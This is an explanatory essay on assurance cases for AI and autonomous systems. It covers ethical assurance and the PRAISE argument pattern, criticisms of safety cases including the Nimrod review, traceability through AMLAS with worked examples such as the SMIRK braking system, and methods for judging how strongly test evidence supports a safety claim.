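Even if the hospital fixed the late readings and had a sound safety case, its tool could still serve some patients much better than others. Burr and Leslie, of the Alan Turing Institute, make a similar point about power stations, which can run safely and reliably while polluting their surroundings. They also object that AI developers' datasheets, audits and bias tests are disorganised and lack a unifying purpose. Their proposal, ethical assurance, uses the structure of an assurance case to support claims about goals such as fairness and explainability.

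A project team using ethical assurance repeatedly reflects on what its ethical goals require, acts to meet them, and collects evidence to justify the claim that it has succeeded. Burr and Leslie's example is a hypothetical tool that sorts incoming patients by their risk of getting worse. An ethical goal is better if it specifies the tool, the healthcare professionals who will use it, the setting, and a defined notion of health equity, because "This tool is fair" would be too vague.

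The team then makes claims about how it ran the project as well as about the tool. For example, people with poor access to healthcare may be missing from the data, or their records may misstate how common a disease is among them. The team could claim that a panel of clinical experts and social care workers checked for this bias before anyone built the model, and cite the panel's report.

The warrant is harder to supply. Suppose the team adjusts the model so that its output is uncorrelated with a protected attribute such as ethnicity. Test results can show that the adjustment worked, but not that this was the right kind of fairness. Burr and Leslie suggest arguing that a representative group of stakeholders and experts chose the technique after deliberation. That gives the choice some legitimacy, but the group could still choose a measure that harms some patients. The team would therefore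 also need evidence of how the measure affects patients in practice.

This participation is the main difference from traditional safety cases. Burr and Leslie treat ethical principles as starting points and want affected people to help decide what they mean in each context. They made their diagrams simpler than GSN so that non-specialists could take part. They also want people to question the finished case, and cite the philosopher Onora O'Neill's view that trust requires ways to "actively check" one another's claims.

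A company might use an ethical assurance case as public relations. Burr and Leslie reply that an argument open to criticism is more likely to reveal its gaps. This is true only if the company publishes the case and somebody with enough time and expertise reads it. Burr and Leslie acknowledge that intellectual property rights and limited technical knowledge are obstacles. They also expect complaints about the burden on small organisations, and answer that low-risk projects can use a lighter version and that teams can reuse impact assessments and other documents they already produce.

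*Fair by design* (Kaas, Burr and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to a tool that predicts high blood pressure in people with type 2 diabetes. It also explains why a statistical test cannot settle whether a system is fair, using the dispute over COMPAS, a system that predicts whether defendants in the United States will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS was more likely to label black defendants wrongly as high risk and white defendants wrongly as low risk. Its defenders replied that a given score meant roughly the same likelihood of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Both sides used a recognised measure of fairness, so the company that made COMPAS needed a reason for preferring one, and the public could not see its reasoning. With an assurance case, the company would at least have had to write down its reason, though it could have kept the case private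 too.

### The PRAISE pattern and the test of reasonable rejection

Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022), in *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, work out more of the argument in advance. Their PRAISE pattern is a reusable template for arguing that it would be ethically acceptable to use a particular system in a particular context. It has four main principles, which they adapt from medical ethics, and a supporting one. The "4+1" label echoes the principles of software safety, but the content is different:

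- **Beneficence:** using the system benefits the people it affects.
- **Non-maleficence:** it does not cause them unjustified harm.
- **Respect for human autonomy:** people can still live and act according to their own reasons.
- **Justice:** the benefits, the remaining risks and the constraints on autonomy are distributed equitably.
- **Transparency, the "+1":** people can get enough information about the system, and about the decisions behind it, to judge the other claims.

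Under PRAISE, using a system is ethically acceptable if the people it affects "could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy it". Only reasonable objections count, so no one has an automatic veto. Porter and colleagues take this standard from the social contract tradition in philosophy, in which fair rules are those that free and equal people would agree to.

They illustrate the pattern with a hypothetical robo-taxi service in a city centre. The team first lists the groups the service would affect, including passengers, pedestrians, residents, human taxi drivers, the operator and the city council. It then draws up three tables showing who gains what, who bears which risks, and whose autonomy the service constrains. For instance, passengers might gain cheaper travel, while pedestrians might face the risk of a collision and lose some privacy to the cars' cameras.

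The justice argument brings the three tables together. The team looks for unacceptable combinations, such as a group that bears risks and gets no benefit. Taxi drivers who lose their jobs might be such a group, in which case the team would need to offer them something like retraining. If the team cannot remove an unacceptable combination, it should not deploy the system. The team also checks whether the service would entrench existing inequalities, perhaps because disabled passengers could not use the cars.

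Finally, the affected groups, or their trusted representatives, discuss the whole distribution with specialists from several disciplines. They go back and forth between ethical principles, their intuitions about particular problems, and technical, financial and legal facts. They adjust the plan until everyone can endorse it without an unpalatable compromise.

For the hospital tool, this process would identify a possible problem that the safety case left out. Patients with sparse medical records might get little benefit from the tool while bearing most of the risk that a missing flag falsely reassures staff, and the average accuracy figure would not show this.

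PRAISE helps people identify such questions more than it helps answer them. Porter and colleagues leave open how to measure psychological harm or loss of privacy, how much of either is tolerable, and when a constraint on autonomy becomes "undue", so two conscientious teams could reach different conclusions about the same system. Powerful participants might also dominate the discussion. One suggested remedy, drawn from the philosopher John Rawls, is for everyone to reason as if they did not know their own position in society, but a robo-taxi operator would struggle to set aside its role.

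### Why write the argument down

A hospital that starts using an AI tool after completing a checklist has concluded, without writing the argument down, that the completed checklist makes the tool safe enough. Every decision to use a system depends on such an argument, and people can examine it properly only if somebody states it. Assurance cases state the argument, which seems to be the best reason for using them.

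*Understanding and Evaluating Assurance Cases*, a report in NASA's archive, calls the explicit argument the main novelty of assurance cases, since standards essentially specify only the evidence developers must produce. In principle, an explicit argument also lets developers adapt their assurance to an unusual system or a new technique without waiting for a new standard. That is a considerable advantage for AI, where techniques change faster than committees usually write standards.

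Aviation provides some indirect support. Rushby (2016), a computer scientist at the research institute SRI, notes that the DO-178C standard, which leaves its argument implicit, lists 71 objectives for the most critical aircraft software. He says this seems to work, since no aircraft incident has resulted from mistakes in implementing the software. But several have resulted from faults in the software's requirements. As in the Warsaw landing, what people specified differed from what they intended. An explicit argument directs attention to the step from intention to specification, although Rushby's observation does not show that it would have prevented any of the incidents.

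Explicit arguments also make disagreement more precise. A doctor can accept the hospital's test result and reject only the assumption about when readings arrive. ICO's *Argument-based assurance cases*, guidance from the UK data protection regulator, adds that a supplier can give the public a summary in plain language while letting auditors see the full argument and any confidential evidence. The hospital could ask for the supplier's case before buying the tool and check whether the assumptions in it hold on its own wards.

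### Confirmation bias

The best-known critic of safety cases is Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Her paper *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) drew wide attention after the Deepwater Horizon oil disaster, during the US debate over whether to require safety cases offshore. According to Hawkins's summary, she argues that developers often write safety cases after finishing the design, treat them as paperwork, and fall into confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias.

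Leveson (2014), in the mailing-list thread *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, argued that a required process avoids the problem because developers who must follow it do not choose which information to give the regulator. This is an advantage, but the people who write the process have to decide which dangers it should cover, and they can be wrong too. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, points out that prescriptive rules imply that companies will be safe if they follow them, which is as hard to prove as any safety case.

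Hawkins responds to the charge of bias by requiring developers to search for challenges to their argument as they write it. Wilkinson relies on the regulator, and says the offshore regimes in the UK and Australia emphasise rigorous official scrutiny of every safety case for this reason. Both remedies should help, but neither is dependable for AI, because developers may be too lenient with their own arguments and many AI systems have no regulator with the staff and powers to examine a case thoroughly. Where nobody outside the company will challenge the argument, Leveson's criticism remains largely unanswered.

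### Nimrod and "paper safety"

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, which the manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up with QinetiQ as independent adviser. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led an official review, which reported in 2009. In passages reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*, he called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and said it had missed the key dangers.

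*Normalisation of Deviance* (London Review of Books) quotes Haddon-Cave's account of how this happened. The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, but those involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they were documenting a conclusion they had already reached. In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) described a culture of "paper safety" at the expense of real safety. His complaints about safety cases included their length, obscure language, routine outsourcing, and lack of input from the people who operated the aircraft.

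Nimrod is strong evidence that a safety case can give false confidence, even with an independent adviser, but weaker evidence against safety cases as a method. Haddon-Cave concluded that the aircraft would not have been lost if the safety case had been prepared with proper skill, care and attention. He wanted to reform safety cases, and proposed calling them "risk cases" to remind their writers not to assume safety. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* lists six principles from his review, which say that safety cases should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite.

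But defenders can't explain away every failure by saying that people applied the method badly. If ordinary organisations under commercial pressure usually produce poor safety cases, that counts against the method as well as the organisations. Hawkins, who supports safety cases, concedes that there are many more examples of ineffective use than of good practice. A poor argument may also be hard to recognise. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, warn that logical fallacies can undermine a system's safety claims, and classify the fallacies so that developers and reviewers can remove them. Writing the argument down at least lets reviewers look for them.

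### Whether assurance cases make systems safer

Leveson also claims in her 2011 paper that some industries using safety cases, such as offshore oil, had "experienced much higher accident rates". Wilkinson replies that she gave no source and that published North Sea data do not support her claim. He is not neutral, since he helped to develop the UK offshore regime and was the main architect of Australia's offshore safety authority. The British figures he cites begin in the late 1990s, several years after the UK introduced its regime, so they cannot be used to compare accident rates before and after.

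Better figures might not settle the question, because major accidents are rare and many other things affect safety. Wilkinson adds that minor injuries, which are common enough to count, do not track the risk of a disaster. He also questions Leveson's comparison with American nuclear submarines, which have relied on prescriptive rules. One organisation runs a few similar classes of submarine, whereas many companies run offshore platforms of very different designs. AI is more like the offshore industry in this respect, so it is harder to write detailed rules that suit every system.

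Wilkinson draws on a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that the UK's offshore rules had improved how companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations in such a structured way. Vectra found mixed views on safety culture, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost. But the review covered "perceived" benefits and disadvantages, and a company may wrongly believe that a process made it safer.

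Later reviews for NASA had a similar limitation. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill's *Current Practices in Constructing and Evaluating Assurance Cases With Applications to Aviation* (2015) described twelve uses of assurance cases in a range of fields and reviewed the methods for evaluating them. Their second report, *Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"* (2017), identified seven claims that people make for the method, including that assurance cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone, organise information and allocate responsibility better, and offer an efficient route to certification.

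Habli, Alexander and Hawkins point out in *Safety Cases* that the 2017 findings came entirely from published literature and interviews, and that the literature contained very little systematic empirical work. They call the overall evidence for the value of safety cases "poor" and describe published accounts of successful projects as little more than detailed anecdotes. Their verdict is more credible because all three work at the University of York, where researchers developed GSN. They reject some criticisms, such as the idea that developers only write safety cases at the end of a project, but they take the risk of confirmation bias seriously.

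Their main defence is that nobody has shown that most other safety activities work either, including, as Graydon and Holloway noted, software standards. This is a fair reply to anyone who would replace assurance cases with a standard because they think the standard has been shown to work. But it gives no reason to adopt assurance cases, which use money and attention that could go to testing or redesign. Habli and colleagues therefore think researchers should ask whether and when safety cases are better than the alternatives.

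To answer that, they want theories of how safety cases change what people do. Writing the argument may help engineers understand their system better. If so, software that generated the argument automatically could remove most of the benefit. Or the main benefit may come from giving reviewers something specific to challenge, in which case it would matter less who or what wrote the argument. Researchers could test part of this cheaply. They could give two groups of reviewers the same test results for the hospital tool, one with a checklist and the other with a written argument, and count how many people in each group asked when the night-shift readings arrived.

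## Tracing high-level claims down to test results

If an assurance case has the "vertical" feature from Synoptix's list for techUK, a reader can trace a principle such as safety down to the measurements behind it, or a failed test up to the claims it weakens. In the hospital case, this helps a reviewer who asks when the night-shift readings arrived to see how a test result affects the claims. The result of the repeated test with late readings undermines the subclaim about flagging, and therefore the top-level claim, but does not affect the subclaim about how quickly the review team arrives.

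### How conventional software keeps the links

Engineers of conventional software build this chain by refining each requirement into more detailed ones. For the infusion pump that could register one keystroke as several, an invented chain might run:

1. The pump must not deliver a higher dose than the nurse meant to enter.
2. The software must register each key press exactly once.
3. After a signal from a key, the software must ignore further signals from that key for 50 milliseconds.
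4. A short piece of code does this, and a test with 10,000 simulated key presses shows that each one registers once.

The engineers record the links in a traceability matrix, a table that matches each requirement to the more detailed requirements, code or tests that serve it. An empty row means nobody has dealt with that requirement. If the test fails, the engineers can follow the links up to the claim about doses, and if someone changes the keypad, they can follow the links down to see what to retest. However, the matrix does not record why a link should hold, and in the Warsaw landing one of the links did not hold.

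### The semantic gap

Machine learning removes the middle of this chain. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers typically replace detailed specifications with representative data. "Identify pedestrians" is still at the top and test results at the bottom, but no line of code deals with, say, a pedestrian under an umbrella.

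The difficulty starts at specification, before anyone collects data. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and Lawton, 2019) uses "semantic gap" for situations that lack the normal conditions for completely specifying what a system should do. *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) gives the example of driving from York to London. People are good at such partly defined goals because they fill in the details on the way. A machine driver has to make those decisions itself, and its designers cannot list them all in advance.

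The designers instead express their intention through a dataset and a metric, and either can omit part of it. The dataset may contain no people carrying umbrellas, although the designers certainly meant "pedestrian" to include them. A metric such as the share of pedestrians detected gives equal weight to a person on the pavement and a person in the car's path. Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* that missing the person on the pavement may hardly matter, while missing the one in the car's path could be catastrophic.

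Burton, Habli and Lawton also describe a "responsibility gap", where the normal conditions for holding people morally responsible for harm are missing. The two gaps seem related, since if nobody specified how a car should treat an unusual pedestrian, it is harder to say who decided it. Researchers have not closed these gaps. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, say only that combining extensions to conventional methods "may go some way" to reducing them.

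### The six stages of AMLAS

The best-developed attempt to rebuild the chain from high-level claims to test results is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which University of York researchers published in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). Each of its six stages supplies a template, in Goal Structuring Notation, for part of a safety case. The table is based on the 2025 account by Paterson and colleagues.

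| Stage | Main inputs | Main outputs | What the argument claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the whole system; descriptions of the system, its environment and the component | Safety requirements for the component | The component meets these requirements in the defined environment |
| 2. Requirements | The component's safety requirements | Measurable requirements for the model's performance and robustness | The measurable requirements preserve the intent of the component's requirements, and the model meets them |
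| 3. Data | The model's requirements | Data requirements; separate datasets for development, internal testing and verification | The data requirements are sufficient, and the data meet them |
| 4. Learning | The model's requirements; development and internal test data | A model, a log of design decisions and internal test results | The development approach was appropriate, and the model passes the internal tests |
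| 5. Verification | The model, its requirements and the verification data | Verification results | The model meets its requirements on data that played no part in its development |
| 6. Deployment | The model; descriptions of the system, its environment and its hardware | A log of assumptions; results of tests in the full system | The component's requirements still hold in the full system, and staff will deal with any assumption that fails |

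The semantic gap is most visible in Stage 2. In Paterson and colleagues' worked example, a car must detect stop signs in 95% of frames within 80 metres, report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. The developers replace all three requirements with a minimum score of 0.90 on one metric, mean average precision, which combines missed signs, false detections and position errors. They must then show that a model with this score meets each original requirement, because a good result on one could hide a poor result on another.

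In stage 3, the data must be relevant to the place of use, complete in the conditions they cover, accurately labelled, and balanced between the kinds of object the model must recognise. Developers often have to return to an earlier stage. For example, when doctors began using an AI tool for diagnosing prostate cancer, its safety team found that the tool could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the tissue. The original analysis had not included this hazard, so the team went back to stage 1.

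ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles, covers how to derive safety requirements for an AI system and how to manage its data. Paterson and colleagues list it among the industry guidance that AMLAS has supported. Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace* that most of the specification's technical content would be useful outside the car industry, because it does more than patch AI into a conventional approach.

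### From a pedestrian crossing to a dataset

Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, used a forerunner of AMLAS to trace a road-safety goal down to data. They started by requiring the whole system, a self-driving car in the UK, to stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. They estimated that a car travelling at 60 km/h on a damp road needs about 50 metres to stop comfortably, so its detector must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing from that distance. The camera records 30 frames a second and the next component ignores changes that last a single frame, so they allowed the detector to miss a pedestrian in at most one frame in five.

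They wrote down the derivation, so a reader can check it. They assume that the car loses 20 km/h every second. At that rate it would stop in three seconds and travel about 25 metres, since its average speed while braking is 30 km/h. The 50-metre requirement is therefore stricter than their assumptions justify, though the mistake is on the safe side.

The 50-metre requirement leads to a data requirement that the images show crossings from the full range of distances at which the car has to make decisions. Other data requirements are for British types of crossing and a sufficient range of pedestrians and weather. Gauerhof and colleagues checked JAAD, a public collection of driving videos from North America and Eastern Europe, against these requirements. It had no British crossings, umbrellas or people with disabilities, and most of its pedestrians were much closer than 50 metres.

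A detector trained on JAAD had a miss rate of 29% on a standard metric that averages over detector settings. The rate was 47% for the smallest pedestrians in the test, who would usually be the furthest away. But neither figure shows whether the detector missed a pedestrian in more than one frame in five, and the team could not yet test that. Deriving requirements from conditions on the road had produced one for which nobody had evidence, a gap that the standard metric alone would not have exposed.

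### From emergency braking to a test result

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, adapted many of these requirements for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs in a simulator. They believe theirs is the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by people other than its authors. They restricted SMIRK to rural roads in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The chain runs through the six stages as follows:

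1. **Scoping:** SMIRK must brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. It could fail by missing a pedestrian or by "ghost braking" when nobody is there.
2. **Requirements:** the model may miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. In other words, its recall, the share of real pedestrians that it detects, must be at least 93%. It may also make no more than one false detection per 1,000 images within 80 metres.
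3. **Data:** the images must show every type of pedestrian that SMIRK could meet, at distances from 10 to 100 metres, including some who are partly hidden.
4. **Learning:** the team trains a model and tests it on 139,526 images.
5. **Verification:** it tests the model again on 208,884 other images, including children, whom it had kept out of the internal test data.
6. **Deployment:** it tests the whole braking system in 38 simulated scenarios, 25 with a pedestrian and 13 with an object such as a cone, and repeats scenarios with small random changes.

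The internal tests show how a failure can weaken a higher-level claim. The model made 444 false detections in 105,588 images, about four times the limit, which weakened the claim that SMIRK would avoid ghost braking. Adding the team's anomaly detector, which rejects images unlike the training data, cut the false detections to 13. But it also rejected some real pedestrians, so the number missed within 50 metres rose from 173 to 193. The team therefore had to check the claim about missed pedestrians as well. That claim still held easily, because the model missed only about 0.3% of them.

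Despite this average, the model had a serious weakness in detecting partly hidden pedestrians. Before the team added the anomaly detector, the model missed 191 pedestrians in the whole internal test. Of these, 169 were partly hidden, although partly hidden pedestrians appeared in only 778 of the 139,526 images. The model's recall for them was 78%, so it missed them at about three times the overall limit of 7%.

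SMIRK's traceability matrix links the 7% limit to only one data requirement, to include every type of pedestrian. It links the requirement for partly hidden pedestrians to the robustness requirements, which require the model to perform as specified in all situations within its operating conditions. Someone who followed only the links from the 7% limit would find nothing wrong. Borg and colleagues report the exception but still treat the consistent results for other groups as support for the robustness requirements. Whether the exception is tolerable depends partly on how often real pedestrians are partly hidden, which can't be determined from the matrix.

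### Complete links with doubtful numbers

SMIRK's chain is also weak at the top, because the rationale for its 7% limit and related 93% accuracy target does not start from a tolerable number of collisions. Borg and colleagues say that an earlier study inspired the limit. They took the accuracy target from an example in the AMLAS guidance and tested whether SMIRK could meet it.

Shahbeigi and colleagues, who include several of the creators of AMLAS, acknowledge that it gives only high-level guidance on this step. They tried to derive the numbers for a system that keeps a car in its lane on an American highway. The chance of the car leaving the safe area must be below one in 100 million per hour. From this they derive that the error in the car's estimated position must not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames. At the lowest level, the model that detects lane markings needs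 an accuracy of at least 88.9%, a recall above 91% and a precision (the share of its detections that are real) above 99.5%. A table points to a written justification for every link in this chain.

Some of these justifications are weak. One calculation allows errors in at most 2.7% of frames, which would require 97.3% accuracy. After considering safeguards elsewhere in the system and validation results, Shahbeigi and colleagues settle on 88.9%, which allows about four times as many errors, and leave the full derivation to later work. Another link turns the 0.66-metre limit into a limit of 0.66 on the mean squared error. But a mean squared error of 0.66 square metres corresponds to a typical error of about 0.81 metres, which exceeds the original limit.

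The table makes these problems easier to find. But traceability shows only which evidence supports a claim, not whether that evidence is strong enough, and a table with no empty cells may discourage people from checking.

### From fairness to a metric

A chain of safety claims often includes a physical quantity, such as a braking distance, that constrains the numbers below it. Fairness has no equivalent, so it takes more argument to get from the principle to a metric. *Justified Evidence Collection for Argument-based AI Fairness Assurance* (Sabuncuoglu, Burr and Maple, 2025) starts with a goal, such as fair outcomes in a particular setting, and breaks it down into claims about properties of the system. The paper's software then collects evidence for these claims from the documents in which developers record a model's performance and the origins of its data. The software can keep the evidence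 up to date, but people still have to decide which notion of fairness to measure and to justify that choice.

Two common fairness metrics, equal error rates and statistical parity, can conflict even when a tool makes no mistakes. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for housing help, and 500 applications from group A and 200 from group B are urgent. A perfect tool would flag those 700 people. It would satisfy equal error rates because it makes no errors in either group, but fail statistical parity, which requires it to flag the same share of each group. To achieve parity with 700 flags, it would have to flag 350 people from each group, missing 150 urgent cases in group A and wrongly flagging 150 people in group B.

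This seems to favour equal error rates, but the figures may be unfair. If group B has fewer urgent cases only because caseworkers failed to record them, a tool that matches the records will miss those cases too, and parity may be closer to what the agency meant by fairness. A failed parity test therefore weakens the fairness claim only if the assurance case explains why parity matters here.

The dispute over COMPAS showed that each side can have a recognised metric in its favour. Kaas and colleagues add that developers can game a metric, especially parity, by artificially selecting people from one group until the numbers match. They also object that fairness metrics usually consider only the people about whom a system makes predictions. An agency that traced fairness to error rates alone would leave out the caseworkers who have to use the tool, and would not ask whether applicants had any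 say in how it defined need.

### Models without a single specification

AMLAS begins with a particular system in a particular environment. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) defines a general-purpose model as one that developers create without explicitly considering the final system in which it will operate. A large language model, which can draft letters, write code or answer medical questions, therefore has no single set of requirements to trace. Paterson and colleagues say that AMLAS is mainly for models that learn from labelled examples, not models of this kind.

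The developer of such a model can still trace claims about particular dangers to test results. For example, a claim that the model will not help a novice make a known biological weapon can be traced to tests of what the model knows and to experts' attempts to get around its safeguards. But Habli and colleagues point out that this harm also requires someone with hostile intentions and the necessary resources. Tests of the model can support only part of the claim, so the researchers want safety cases to connect such tests to arguments about the wider system and society.

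An organisation that uses the model for one task can trace more. If a hospital used a language model to summarise patients' notes, it could require every summary to include all the drug allergies in the notes, turn this requirement into a recall threshold, and test the model against it on notes from its own wards. This resembles most of the AMLAS stages, but the hospital could do little about the training data, which nobody chose to meet its requirement. If a summary left out an allergy, the hospital could trace the failure up to its own safety claim. To find the cause, it could check the notes, its instructions to the model and the model version, but it probably could not identify what in the training had led to the omission.

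## Evidence strong enough to defend a decision

Robust assurance, the last feature in Synoptix's list for techUK, is assurance strong enough for a decision-maker to defend when critics challenge it. For example, a hospital director who approves an AI tool may later have to explain that decision to a regulator, a coroner or a patient's family, after critics have had time to look for weak points in the evidence.

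The technical robustness of the model is only one of the claims that a case may have to support. In ICO guidance, the argument for the claim "system is sufficiently robust" is that the developers trained the model on altered examples that imitate harsh real-world conditions, and the evidence is a record of this training. Without that record, the director cannot defend the claim, even if the model is robust. Good evidence that a model is fragile, however, would make it easy to defend a decision not to use it.

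### Assurance 2.0

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) presents a demanding method for judging whether a case is strong enough. It keeps the usual structure of claims, arguments and evidence but sets stricter rules for each.

The first rule concerns the reasoning steps in an argument. A step is deductive if true subclaims guarantee the claim above them, and inductive if they only make it likely. The hospital concludes that using the tool is acceptably safe because three hazards are controlled. This step is inductive, because a fourth hazard could make the tool unsafe even if all three subclaims were true. It becomes deductive if the hospital adds a "side claim" that the log contains every significant hazard. The hospital had already stated this as an assumption, but Bloomfield and Rushby want evidence for it, such as a record of who searched for hazards and how. The uncertainty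 remains, but it is now in an explicit claim that critics can challenge. For the early stages of a project, when many steps are still inductive, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding a side claim that reads "something missing here" and leaving it visibly unsupported.

They also separate what a test measured from what the result means. A test may show that "the tool flagged 276 of 300 patients in time," but the useful claim is that "the tool will flag at least 90% of such patients on our wards." Getting from the first claim to the second takes a separate argument, and this step failed in the hospital's case.

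Like Hawkins, Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to search for defeaters. They also want developers to record each defeater and its answer, much as engineers keep a hazard log. One way to search is to have a second team write a countercase, which argues that the system is unsafe. Writing a countercase is easier than arguing that the system is safe, because a single strong defeater is enough.

A finished case must meet the standard of indefeasibility, a term from the philosophy of knowledge. A belief is justified in this sense when people have dealt with every doubt they identified and no credible new information would change the conclusion. This does not require certainty. The director could accept that a network fault might occasionally delay readings by a few minutes, provided somebody had examined the problem and shown that the risk was negligible. A known but unexamined doubt would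 make the case defeasible.

The standard's weak point is that a credible doubt nobody has thought of would also defeat the case. Before anyone asked about night shifts, the hospital could have sincerely judged its case indefeasible. An assessor can check who looked for defeaters and how hard they looked, but cannot confirm that they found them all.

### How much a test result should count

Evidence can be fully consistent with a claim and still give no reason to believe it. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a test oracle, the means by which testers decide whether a system's output is correct. Suppose the developers checked their oracle extensively against the previous version of the system, and the requirements have since changed slightly. An oracle that misjudges the new requirements would have passed that check just as a sound one would, so the check is no evidence that the oracle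 is right about them.

The general method is to ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true, and how likely if it were false. I. J. Good, who worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing during the Second World War, measured the weight of evidence as:

log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

One way to measure how strongly evidence E supports claim C is to divide P(E | C), the probability of seeing E if C is true, by P(E | not C), the probability of seeing E if C is false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence is irrelevant to the claim. The further the ratio rises above 1, the more the evidence supports the claim, while a ratio below 1 means the evidence counts against it. Philosophers call formulas of this kind confirmation measures.

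Before running any tests, the hospital could have compared two test designs. The original test gave the tool each reading at the time a nurse took it. The alternative would have given it only the readings that staff had entered by each hour. All the probabilities in this table are invented.

| | Original test | Test with readings as entered |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a pass if the tool will work on the wards | 0.95 | 0.90 |
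| Chance of a pass if it will not | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Ratio | 1.2 | 18 |
| Confidence after a pass, starting from 50% | 54% | 95% |

The original test is poor evidence because a tool that fails when readings arrive late would probably pass it. Final confidence alone would not show this. A director who was 95% confident before the test would be about 96% confident after a pass, but nearly all of that confidence came from before the test.

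Bloomfield and Rushby usually want assessors to make rough judgements, such as "low" and "high", rather than calculate these figures. Such judgements are enough to expose a test that a bad system would pass, and they can also show that a claim needs rewording. For example, almost any system will eventually pass 1,000 tests if assessors ignore its failures, so "passed 1,000 tests" should become "passed 1,000 tests in succession, with no other failures".

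### The limits of testing alone

Even a well-designed test can require more data than anyone could reasonably collect. Suppose a company wants to claim that its self-driving fleet averages at least 3.85 million km between collisions.

Assume that collisions happen at random and at a constant rate. If the mean distance between them is m, the probability of driving a distance d without one is e^(−d/m). To support the claim at 95% confidence, the fleet must drive so far without a collision that a fleet with a mean of only m would have had at most a 5% chance of doing the same:

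e^(−d/m) = 0.05, so d = −ln(0.05) × m ≈ 3.00 × m

For a mean of 3.85 million km, that comes to about 11.5 million km. A hundred cars each driving 500 km a day would need almost eight months to cover that distance. If they had one collision, the total would rise to about 18 million km by the same reasoning. The result would apply only to the kinds of road, the weather and the software in the test.

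A redundant design can greatly reduce the data needed. A redundant system has separate ways to do the same job and fails only when all of them fail together. Suppose, for illustration, that a car must miss no more than one obstacle in 10,000. Testing the whole system would take about 30,000 obstacles without a miss. If the car has two detectors that fail independently, each can miss up to one obstacle in 100, and roughly 300 obstacles are enough to test each detector.

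The figure of one missed obstacle in 10,000 holds only if the detectors fail independently. If fog blinds both at once, the car may miss far more, and neither of the small tests would show it. Measuring directly how often the two fail together would again require a huge dataset, so the developers have to argue for independence from the design, for example by showing that the detectors use different kinds of sensor and learned from different data.

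Zhao, Salako and colleagues similarly argue that assessors of safety-critical systems in general need a rigorous way to combine operational test results with evidence from design and verification. They add that machine learning rules out most established methods of gaining assurance, which makes operational testing more important. AI developers therefore rely more on operational testing but have less other evidence to combine with it.

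Some evidence can come only from use. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini note that nobody can show with meaningful figures that a self-driving vehicle is as safe as society requires until people have used it extensively. They propose expanding its use in steps, so that each period of safe driving supports a somewhat larger fleet while the risk of accidents stays acceptable. The public still bears some risk from a vehicle that is not yet fully assured, but much less than if the company had launched it everywhere at once.

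### Doubts about the tests themselves

The driving calculation treats every recorded result as correct. In machine learning, test data may contain labelling errors and may not resemble what the system will meet in use. *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements* (Burton, Herd and Zacchi, 2024) offers a way to account for uncertainty about the evidence when judging whether a component meets a safety requirement.

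Suppose a component must achieve a recall of at least 98%, and it passes 39,800 of 40,000 tests, a recall of 99.5%. If every test is sound, the 95% interval is only about 99.4% to 99.6%, so the component seems to meet its target comfortably. Allowing for slight doubts about the labels and about how representative the tests are could lower the estimate to 98.76%, which is still above the target, but the lower end of the interval would fall below 98%. A decision-maker who had approved the component based on the 99.5% estimate would have trouble defending the decision.

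The calculation uses subjective logic, a form of probability that records ignorance separately from belief and disbelief. Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, give the formulas. For r passes and s failures:

- belief = r / (r + s + 2)
- disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

With 39,800 passes and 200 failures, belief is 0.99495, disbelief 0.00500 and uncertainty 0.00005. The assessor then decides how far to trust the tests. The method multiplies belief and disbelief by that degree of trust and assigns the remainder to uncertainty. To produce a single estimate, it counts half of the uncertainty as success.

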